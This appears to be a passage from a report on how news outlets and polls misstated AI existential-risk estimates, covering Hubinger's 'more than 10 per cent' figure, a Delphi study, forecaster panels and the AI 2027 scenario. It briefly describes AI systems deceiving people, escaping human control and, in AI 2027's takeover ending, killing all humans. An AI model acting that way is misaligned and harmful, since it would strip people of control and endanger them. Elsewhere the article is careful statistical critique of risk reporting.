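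Other errors concerned who was speaking. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) called Hubinger a "former" employee and argued that this gave his remarks special weight. He still worked at Anthropic, which makes his remark about the missing plan more surprising, since he was describing his own team's work. The Irish Times credited the forecast to a "whistleblower" researcher at Anthropic, a description that fits Coxon, who gave no percentage. TechSpot appears to have attributed to Coxon the remarks that Marks made about "the next few years" and senior staff. The newsletter Interconnects correctly attributed the resignation thread to Coxon and the figure to Hubinger.

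Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, rounded "more than 10" down to 10. Her summary kept Hubinger's remark that current risks are low but added "without proper safeguards", a condition he had not stated. If the risk without proper safeguards is 10 per cent, the overall risk is lower, because somebody might put them in place. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* asked in its headline why companies do nothing "despite knowing" that AI could kill everyone within a decade, although the article says that Hubinger "personally believes" it.

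One report made the claims milder. In the Associated Press story that PBS published, only "some working on AI development" fear that AI could "threaten human life" before the decade is over. A cautious editor may have preferred "some" because it is easier to defend than "the people building AI", but it is not what Coxon claimed. "Threaten human life" could also describe a danger to only a few people.

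### Reports that kept the qualifications

Keeping the hedges took little space. NDTV explained in two short sentences that the figure was "Hubinger's own estimate" and not Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) quoted "I personally think" and wrote that two employees had confirmed "some" of Coxon's assertions, which left open how far they agreed with the others. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* mentioned the low risk from existing models in its second paragraph, before quoting the post.

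Financial Express was the most thorough. It called the number a personal assessment, not a scientific prediction. It also explained that Hubinger was worried about future systems and that there was "no hard data" behind such claims. But it put quotation marks around a sentence he hadn't written, about a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans". That wording, which other outlets also used, merges his two sentences. Taken literally, it gives the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, whereas Hubinger seems to have meant the chance that AI will kill everyone.

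Two reports qualified Hubinger's estimate but overstated other points. NDTV noted that the estimate was his alone, but a few paragraphs earlier it had opened with an unsupported claim of agreement, saying that he had said aloud "what a lot of people in artificial intelligence only whisper". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explained that a subjective probability of an unprecedented event is not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. But it also wrote that Anthropic "is not on a path" to a solution, whereas Hubinger had said, less definitely, that the company was "not clearly on track".

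The number reached politicians within days. Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former minister, cited Hubinger when he wrote to the British prime minister asking for an international treaty on AI. In Washington, Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's thread "exhibit number 739" in the case for his bill on shutting down dangerous AI. Neither man's argument depended on the figure being a consensus. Jones used it fairly if he presented it as one employee's opinion.

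### Whether the number itself misleads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such a number can mislead even when a reporter keeps every hedge. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they published in 2024 and have since reposted with a new preface, they argue that the main effect of p(doom) is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". Most percentages people see come from some method, so they assume that any percentage does. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody should believe it without seeing the evidence.

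Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is induction from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the answer by 20 per cent, which the insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder, but a forecaster in 2015 could compare a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations or forced currency changes. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can learn from any of these whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

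The second way is deduction from a model that everyone trusts. This works reasonably well for asteroid impacts, which are purely physical events, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development. That leaves only subjective judgement, and Hubinger presents his figure as such a judgement with the words "I personally think".

They draw a fairly narrow conclusion, that these particular numbers shouldn't be used in public policy. A government that restricts the release of AI models, for instance, burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast, and it owes them a justification that "an expert said 10 per cent" doesn't provide. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they think numerical forecasts are generally good. Narayanan advises a project that collects experts' forecasts about AI.

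Some of the coverage supports them. Briefly News called Hubinger's figure a "precise probability", although "more than 10 per cent" could mean anything up to 100. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people, including journalists, take a number from an "alignment science lead" as an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting such events. Axios suggested that insiders use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety alarm. Both claims are plausible, but neither Gold nor Axios measured what readers thought. The coverage in Financial Express and The Next Web also shows that some journalists can tell a guess from a measurement.

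The economist Tim Harford took a similar position in the Financial Times, drawing on the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock noticed that experts often escape blame by being vague. Harford writes that Tetlock's solution was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Hubinger's estimate meets the first two conditions better than most because it has a clear outcome and a date. Waiting is harder, because nobody would be left to mark the forecast wrong if he had put the risk too low. Humanity's survival until 2036 wouldn't refute him either, because he may think survival is more likely.

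Tetlock is now working on a project that asks AI systems to forecast a range of AI disasters, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Losses of that size are common enough for people to check the forecasts. Harford reports that the systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. Anything that kills all humans also kills a billion of them, so Hubinger must put the chance of that milder outcome at more than 10 per cent by 2036. His figure is more than twice the systems' figure for 2050, even though theirs covers fourteen more years. But a good record on small disasters may be weak evidence of accuracy about extinction, which is the reference-class problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

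Harford doubts that p(doom) estimates are useful, and suspects that their "ritual exchange" may be a way of avoiding serious conversations about regulation. Josh Marshall is harsher in Talking Points Memo, comparing the practice to a late-night student debate, though he accepts that extinction may be "a very real risk".

Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, answers that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already betting on how large the benefits and harms will be. She argues that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unacknowledged guesses. She doesn't want officials to act on the exact numbers and thinks a worrying estimate should often lead to urgent, more careful study.

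Grace is right that leaving AI unregulated also rests on a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evidence of an existential danger might come too late. But her argument supports a survey better than it supports Hubinger's figure. The AI Impacts medians come from hundreds or thousands of people, whereas his figure is one guess by someone whose job is to work on the risk. She also largely leaves open how a guess can justify regulation. Someone who loses money through a regulation can reasonably ask for more justification than an open admission that it rests on a guess.

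A stated guess has one clear advantage, which is that people can take it apart. Suppose someone explains a 12 per cent estimate like this (the numbers are invented):

- chance that people build superintelligence within ten years: 60 per cent
- chance that they lose control of it, if they build it: 50 per cent
- chance that everyone dies, if they lose control: 40 per cent

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

A sceptic who accepts the last two figures but puts the first at 10 per cent gets 2 per cent overall. Both sides then know they disagree about timing, and evidence on the speed of AI progress could bring them closer. Another critic might dispute the last step. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in effect does so when he says, as Marshall reports, that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the areas from which they expect it to come. Hubinger's posts gave only the final number,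 so readers could make neither objection. The product of three guesses is still a guess, so the exercise can't supply the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor want, but it does show where to look for one.

The Next Web defended reporting the number on different grounds, arguing that it was newsworthy, whether or not it was correct, because the person paid to work on the problem was willing to state it in his own name. This treats the estimate as evidence of what Hubinger believes, which one post is enough to establish. The argument only holds if the reporter attributes the figure to Hubinger by name, because one man's estimate is no evidence of what "researchers" believe.

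### Whether public words hide private fears

Coxon complained that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he heard the same people "express fear privately". If he is right, a journalist who faithfully reports an executive's "could" or "small but real" is passing on an understatement. This is the opposite of the problem discussed so far, in which hedges disappear and leave a claim too strong.

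Several things fit the complaint. Axios journalists talked with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and reported that they were "increasingly spooked". Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned points the same way, because senior staff give most of the interviews. In NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*, Jack Clark spoke of a "non-zero chance", which could mean one in a million or one in two. Hinton has admitted that his private estimate is far higher than the one he usually gives, although the reason he gave was respect for other people's opinions rather than a wish to sound sensible.

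But Coxon named nobody and quoted no private remark, so outsiders can't check what he heard. Anxious people may have confided in him because he was anxious too. Private talk also isn't always more accurate than public talk. Someone who tells a friend after a bad week that "we're all going to die" may give a reporter a lower, more considered estimate the next day. And some executives don't soften their public statements much. Amodei, for example, has told a conference audience that there is a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly".

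Critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI publicly overstate how dangerous they believe AI is, either to raise their valuations or to attract rules that would hold back smaller rivals. That motive is unlikely in Coxon's case. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he judged his colleagues correctly, and it has no bearing on Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, adds that people in the field have been writing about this fear since the mid-2000s, long before the companies had valuations to protect.

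Both suspicions concern a gap between what people say and what they think. Researchers could measure it most simply by randomly dividing the staff of several AI companies into two groups and asking everyone the same question, with the same outcome and date. One group would answer anonymously, and the other would know that their answers would appear under their names. The anonymous estimates would be higher if Coxon is right, especially among senior staff, and lower if the critics are right.

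Employees may not trust a promise of anonymity, but a list experiment can get round this. One group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think there is at least a 25 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by 2036". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30 per cent of the second group agree with the extra statement:

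2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3

Nobody, including the researchers, learns which people they are. This anonymity makes the result less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, so the result would show only a large gap between public and private opinion. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, which is enough for the test if the company allowed it and a reasonable share replied.

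Old messages between executives would be a more direct source. If a court case or official inquiry made them public, researchers could compare what executives wrote to one another about extinction with what they told the press in the same month. Lawyers tend to pick the most damaging messages, though, so a fair comparison would need all the messages or a random sample.

Until someone collects such evidence, a reporter who suspects that an executive is softening the message can ask for a range, a date and the reason for the figure, and report any refusal. Replacing "could" with "will" because of Coxon's account would put words in the mouths of people he didn't name.

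## Structured expert assessments: a Delphi study, a forecasting panel and the International AI Safety Report

In a structured assessment, researchers ask many experts the same question, which specifies the outcome, date and condition. A reporter would otherwise have to ask each expert separately what they had in mind. Two such projects estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. In one, the estimate for the most worrying type of risk was 21.5 per cent. In the other, the median expert gave 0.3 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from how each project defined a catastrophe, and some news reports shortened or changed those definitions.

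### A panel that answers three times

In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. Members give ratings and reasons anonymously, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and members can then revise. Anonymity keeps a famous panellist from swaying the others by reputation. Sharing reasons can also reveal that two people who seem to disagree have only read a definition differently.

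Panel members may also move their answers towards the group's, as Hinton did towards his colleagues'. An outsider can't tell from the final average whether the panel converged because of good arguments or because people dislike disagreeing with the group.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team came from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of Queensland. The team ran the rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. In the later rounds, the team pre-filled each person's earlier answers, so anyone who changed nothing kept their old rating. This probably limited the drift.

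The team wanted people who knew about harms from AI, not AI researchers in general. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or policy think tank, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them, or 20 per cent, completed the survey. The other 109 people, 40 per cent of the panel, seem to have come through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. As with the open letters, no response rate exists for them.

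Saeri and colleagues concede that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's staff were on the panel. Two people can't have moved the averages far, so self-selection among the experts is the more serious concern.

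### Eighteen risks and a three-part definition

The team sorted AI risks into 24 domains, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Participants rated only the domains they knew. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. The study's probability of catastrophic harm is the average number of points participants gave to the catastrophic level.

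Under business as usual, that average was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 domains. The highest was 21.5 per cent, for dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design, followed by 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic measures, five domains stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 above 5 per cent.

A harm was catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something without a price, such as democracy or privacy. Any one of these was enough, and they are far from equal. Shared among everyone alive, the financial loss is small:

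$100 billion ÷ 8 billion people = $12.50 each

The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a trial, because some estimates already put the damage from AI above that amount. The five domains that stayed above 10 per cent even with pragmatic measures include inequality and unemployment. A participant could expect lost jobs to cost workers $100 billion without expecting AI to kill anyone.

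The averages also don't show how many people held each view. If eight participants put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and two put it at 60, the average would be 13.6 per cent, although most of them thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Between 34 and 163 people rated each domain, although a reader might assume from the title of MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that all 272 rated every one.

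The figure of 18 is less certain than it looks. The average for false information was 12.8 per cent, with a margin of error from 8.9 to 18.1, so a similar panel could have put it below 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues chose 10 per cent only as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move some domains across it.

### One chance instead of eighteen

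The Brazilian magazine Exame reported the main finding accurately in one sentence. Exame's *Os perigos mais urgentes da IA, segundo o MIT* (2026) opens with the number of risks, the minimum probability, the date and the condition, and then gives the full definition of a catastrophe. NDTV, NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* and International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) each changed at least one of these details:

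| Source | Probability | What counts as a catastrophe | Condition given with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | At least 10 per cent for each of 18 risks | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | No new AI-specific safeguards |
| Exame | The same | The same | Companies and governments stay on their present course |
| NDTV | A single 10 per cent chance | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses | No more safeguards |
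| NDTV Profit | 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities | "Mass casualties" or $100 billion in losses | None |
| International Business Times, opening sentence | A single 20 per cent chance | Something that "harms humanity or results in a million deaths" | None |

NDTV kept the "or" and the condition but merged 18 separate estimates into one, which makes the experts sound less worried than they were. Someone who gives a 21.5 per cent chance to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone can't give a lower chance to catastrophe from AI of any kind. If all 18 risks had a probability of exactly 10 per cent and were independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

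1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent

The domains overlap, so the estimates are not independent. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability, and GlobeNewswire's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says that the figures should not be combined into one. The averages are therefore compatible with any overall chance from 21.5 per cent upwards, but not with a lower one.

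International Business Times made a different change. Its opening sentence omits the financial threshold, although the full definition appears just above it, under the headline. A reader who goes by that sentence will probably picture a million deaths. Suppose one participant gave a risk 21 per cent, made up like this (the numbers are invented):

- losses above $100 billion, with few deaths: 15 per cent
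- lasting damage to democracy: 4 per cent
- more than a million deaths: 2 per cent

Dropping the "or" turns this into a 21 per cent chance of a million deaths, more than ten times what the participant meant. Replacing "or" with "and" would cause the opposite error, because a disaster that passes both thresholds is rarer than one that passes either. The team asked only for the total, so nobody can work out the true split.

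International Business Times reported in its headline that "one in five" scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The 21.5 per cent is an average probability, not a share of people. If every participant had given that number, all of them would have thought a catastrophe possible. They were also estimating the harm that dangerous capabilities might cause, which goes a step beyond AI developing them.

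NDTV Profit kept separate figures for separate risks but left out the business-as-usual condition. This omission matters for dangerous capabilities, where the estimate falls from 21.5 to about 12 per cent when participants assume pragmatic measures. It also described the risk as "likely" to cause mass casualties or huge losses, although the estimated chance was only about one in five.

Even careful coverage could present one participant's opinion as the study's. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* gives the scenario, the definition and the separate figures. But it attributes the remark that cyberattacks "will be a permanent fixture of AI related risks" to "the study", when one anonymous participant had written it to explain a rating.

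None of this coverage calls the catastrophe figures a consensus, and the study would not support that description. Saeri and colleagues did define consensus for their questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. At least 90 per cent of answers had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 per cent had to match it exactly. By that standard, the panel mostly agreed that users and the public are highly vulnerable and that the developers of general-purpose AI bear most responsibility.

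They set no such standard for the probability of catastrophe, and report that experts "diverge sharply" on it. When participants listed their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of lists. IDM reported this well, writing that the experts "scattered rather than agreed", although its article opened by saying that the panel had found one "very real risk" of an international catastrophe.

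### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for predictions with dates, and measures their accuracy as the dates pass. Some of the forecasters are "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Insider.gr, retelling a Bloomberg article in Greek, gives the results of a question from the spring of 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population:

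| Median answer (per cent) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1 | 0.88 | 2.4 |

The experts' median is three times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about twice theirs for 2100. Insider.gr treats the lower figures as grounds for some optimism, but adds that a 1 in 1,000 chance of so many deaths within four years is hardly reassuring. The experts know more about AI, while the superforecasters have good forecasting records, but those records may be a poor guide to how well they predict disasters on this scale.

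A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, but a harm could count as catastrophic in the Delphi study if it caused about one million deaths or a large enough financial loss. The estimates of 21.5 per cent and 0.3 per cent therefore do not contradict each other. The institute's figures are also medians, whereas Saeri and colleagues used means. They describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a standard that 2 and 20 per cent would meet.

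Surveys that ask about the risk without specifying a date provide a third kind of estimate. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the AI Impacts survey published in September 2026 had a response rate of 10 per cent, and that its median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. A journalist could therefore truthfully write that experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.3, 5, 10 or 21.5 per cent.

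Reporting a single figure also hides the difference between experts and superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues write that "forecasters" in an earlier tournament, whose results the institute published in 2023, estimated roughly a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI this century. They don't say there whether the figure comes from experts, superforecasters or both, although they later cite the same tournament as evidence that experts give much higher probabilities than superforecasters. IDM attributes a figure near 3 per cent to the tournament as a whole.

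The optimistic and pessimistic forecasters disagreed about how large the risk is, but the institute's researchers found one point of agreement. According to Insider.gr, both groups thought the danger would be considerably lower if AI developed more slowly, and both roughly doubled their probabilities when they assumed rapid progress.

A condition also affects the panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The experts' median year in 2026 was 2050, but that holds only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A writer who shortens this to "experts expect AGI by 2050" removes the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century. Suppose a panellist gives the condition an 80 per cent chance and, if it is met, gives even odds that AGI arrives by 2050:

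0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

This panellist thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. Their overall probability would reach 50 per cent later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

The choice of milestone can make a larger difference than the condition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that respondents to one survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Language models drafted most of the review's text under human supervision, but the 69-year gap is believable, since Portfolio gives one of 56 years for the next survey in the series. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation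 and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a review of research, not a survey of opinion. It originated at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The first full edition appeared at the Paris summit in 2025, and a second followed in 2026. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), Yoshua Bengio led a group of 96 experts for the first edition, including an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD.

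The International AI Safety Report can cite work that has not passed peer review. Its authors judge sources by their originality, their impact and how open they are about methods, limitations and opposing views. The report's main purpose is to bring evidence together, including by pointing out where scientists already agree. Bommasani distinguishes this from forming a consensus, by which he means guiding experts towards general agreement based on rigorous evidence. He found no established process for this in AI policy, and warns that people may wrongly think existing bodies provide one.

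He uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations founded in 1988, as his comparison. Governments and organisations nominate its scientists, who meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through discussion instead of a vote. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in calibrated language and may set out competing interpretations. Outside experts review the drafts in several rounds, and the published reports include dissenting comments from authors and reviewers.

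Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to do similar work for AI, so he has a reason to stress what is missing. But he calls the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available and thinks it should keep that role. The United Nations has since set up an IPCC-inspired scientific panel on AI, though Bommasani considered its function still unclear.

A campaigner can accurately write "The International AI Safety Report finds that scientists agree" only about points on which the report identifies existing agreement. If a danger is disputed, a claim such as "96 experts agree that AI could escape human control" would be wrong even if the report discusses that danger at length, because experts can describe a debate together without taking the same side in it.

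Saeri and colleagues write that the two editions "cataloged threats" ranging from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control. This wording is careful, because a threat can be catalogued without any claim about how many experts expect it. Bommasani is less careful in his introduction, where he says that the 2025 edition had "the endorsement of 30 nations". In his fuller account, he says only that 30 countries nominated members of the advisory panel, and a government can nominate an adviser without endorsing everything the panel writes. A politician who read only the introduction could easily tell a parliament that 30 governments accept the findings.

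### Newspaper polls

A newspaper can question experts much faster than a Delphi study or a scientific review can, but it also chooses which of their answers to print. In November 2026 the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk of "humanity's downfall". It defined this as advanced AI causing, before 2050, human extinction or a comparable, permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. The question therefore specified a time frame and an outcome, unlike many personal estimates.

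Omni headlined its summary of the poll *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are divided over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe"). Some researchers thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, while others said too little is known to estimate the risk. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, gave the most pessimistic answers, between 60 and 80 per cent.

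Those three are 6 per cent of the people asked, but theirs are the only probabilities in the summary. The headline is accurate, but someone who remembers one number from the summary will remember theirs. The headline "Professors see up to 80 per cent risk of humanity's downfall" would also have been true, but it would have left out the other 47 answers. The professors also work at the same university, so their answers may not be independent.

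The poll recorded the view that nobody knows enough to estimate the risk, but the people who said this gave no number, so a median would leave them out. In the Delphi study, participants who rated the severity of a risk had to divide 100 points among the levels of harm. They could spread the points widely to show doubt, but they couldn't refuse to divide them and still be included in the result.

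Even when a poll has fixed answers, editors can choose which figures to report. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, and its headline says that almost 40 per cent want to slow the development of advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, appears to describe the same poll but reports that more than half favour "slowing or stopping" it. Both figures can be right if Sandle added those who want to stop development to those who want to slow it. But even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the share of AI researchers generally who favour slowing or stopping could easily be less than half.

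Playtech also reports that 63.7 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad. An editor could have used the same 103 people's answers to report that researchers are more likely to expect AI to help humanity than to harm it.

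## Conditional forecasts: AI 2027 and the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a sharp, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Nobody knows whether one will happen, and forecasts of it depend on conditions, such as AI systems taking over the work of AI researchers. Two publications brought the idea to a wide audience. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes one imagined explosion step by step. A paper of 28 September 2026 by 22 authors examines whether an explosion could happen and what governments should do beforehand. Some journalists reported the first as a firm prediction with a fixed date, and their accounts of the second differ widely in how much certainty they attribute to its authors.

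### A scenario, a most likely year and a median

The AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit, presented AI 2027 as a "scenario forecast" in *Our first project*. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows late that year. The scenario then splits into two endings, an AI takeover and a utopia "(sort of)". In the takeover ending, AI kills all humans by mid-2030.

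A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could go. Adding detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true as a whole. If ten independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance of happening, all ten will happen only about one time in nine. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through, and that any single detail was unlikely. AI 2027 also has two endings that exclude each other, so neither can be what its authors "predict".

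The year in the title was the one that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, considered most likely. Statisticians call this the mode, and it can be years earlier than the median, the date by which the forecaster gives even odds. An invented forecaster shows the difference:

| Year of the explosion | First forecast (per cent) | Revised forecast (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | 20 | 20 |
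| 2028 | 15 | 5 |
| 2029 | 10 | 10 |
| 2030 | 8 | 8 |
| Later, spread over many years, or never | 37 | 47 |

The most likely year in both forecasts is 2027, although the forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that the explosion won't happen that year. The median moves from 2029 to 2030, a delay of one year, but a journalist who compares the old forecast's most likely year, 2027, with the new forecast's median, 2030, will report a delay of three years.

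AI 2027 is named for a year earlier than its team's median forecasts, as the team explained at publication. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Others on the team had later dates, including Lifland, whose median for AGI was 2031. Alexander described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five cases. FutureSearch, which co-wrote one of the supporting forecasts, also put less probability on "soon" than the AI Futures team did.

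### The postponed apocalypse

On 6 January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had changed his dates, under the headline *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity*. Other headlines soon dropped the word "possible". A Bulgarian retelling on Dnes.bg was headlined *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, which means that AI's destruction of humanity "is postponed". In Croatia, Bug.hr's headline, *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, said that he had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. In AI 2027, that destruction is one of two endings and doesn't happen until 2030, so the Croatian headline presents a scenario as a prediction and dates it three years too early.

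Kokotajlo had already answered such headlines on X, where he wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario and added, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". Dnes.bg and tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* printed both statements, though tportal's headline described him as warning of the end of the world by 2027. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* quoted only the first, but reported that the authors had called their scenario just one of the possibilities.

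In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project listed its authors' past medians for AGI. A selection shows how small the delay was compared with earlier changes:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
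| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

After publication, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half, if a year given without a month means the middle of that year. Lifland's median was still 25 years earlier than it had been in 2021.

The AI Futures Project described three kinds of error in the press coverage. It said the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident of 2027. It also said the Guardian, the Daily Mirror, the Independent and the Washington Post had compared the old most likely year with the output of a new forecasting model, and had attributed that model's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's assumptions. The 2034 date for superintelligence in the retellings probably comes from that default forecast. But the authors admitted that they hadn't reported their old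 medians or new most likely years very prominently, and having a year in the title makes the first error more likely.

Bug.hr also gave a different reason for the change. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the shift of roughly three to five years in its median for full coding automation mainly to improvements in how it models AI's contribution to research, and less to new evidence about AI itself. Bug.hr said the main reason was a realisation that AI performs unevenly. In tportal's fuller version, Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, gave that as the reason many other people had changed their timelines.

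Citing a single year also leaves out how unsure the forecasters were. In a December 2025 post, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50 per cent chance by mid-2032 and a 90 per cent chance by 2085. He could have moved his median by several years without ruling out 2027. The same post says there is "nothing close to an expert consensus" on when AGI will arrive.

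### "In 2027 after all"

Ten months later, the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward again. On 5 November 2026, the testing organisation METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress at roughly twice its historical rate. The AI Futures Project responded with an update whose title ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives the full title in its references.

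Mowshowitz quotes the details in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the authors now thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", able to take over AI research completely, would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland's median estimate for its arrival had moved from about 2030 to 2027. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, so either they disagreed about whether this was more likely than not, or they were unsure.

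The title leaves out the condition about a slowdown, and "After All" implies that the authors had been confident of 2027, something they had spent January denying. The condition matters because they were urging companies to pause or slow down. If the companies did, 2027 could pass without an explosion and the forecast would not be wrong. As with the forecasting panel's date for AGI, an event that is "likely" if a condition holds may have less than even odds overall when the condition is in doubt.

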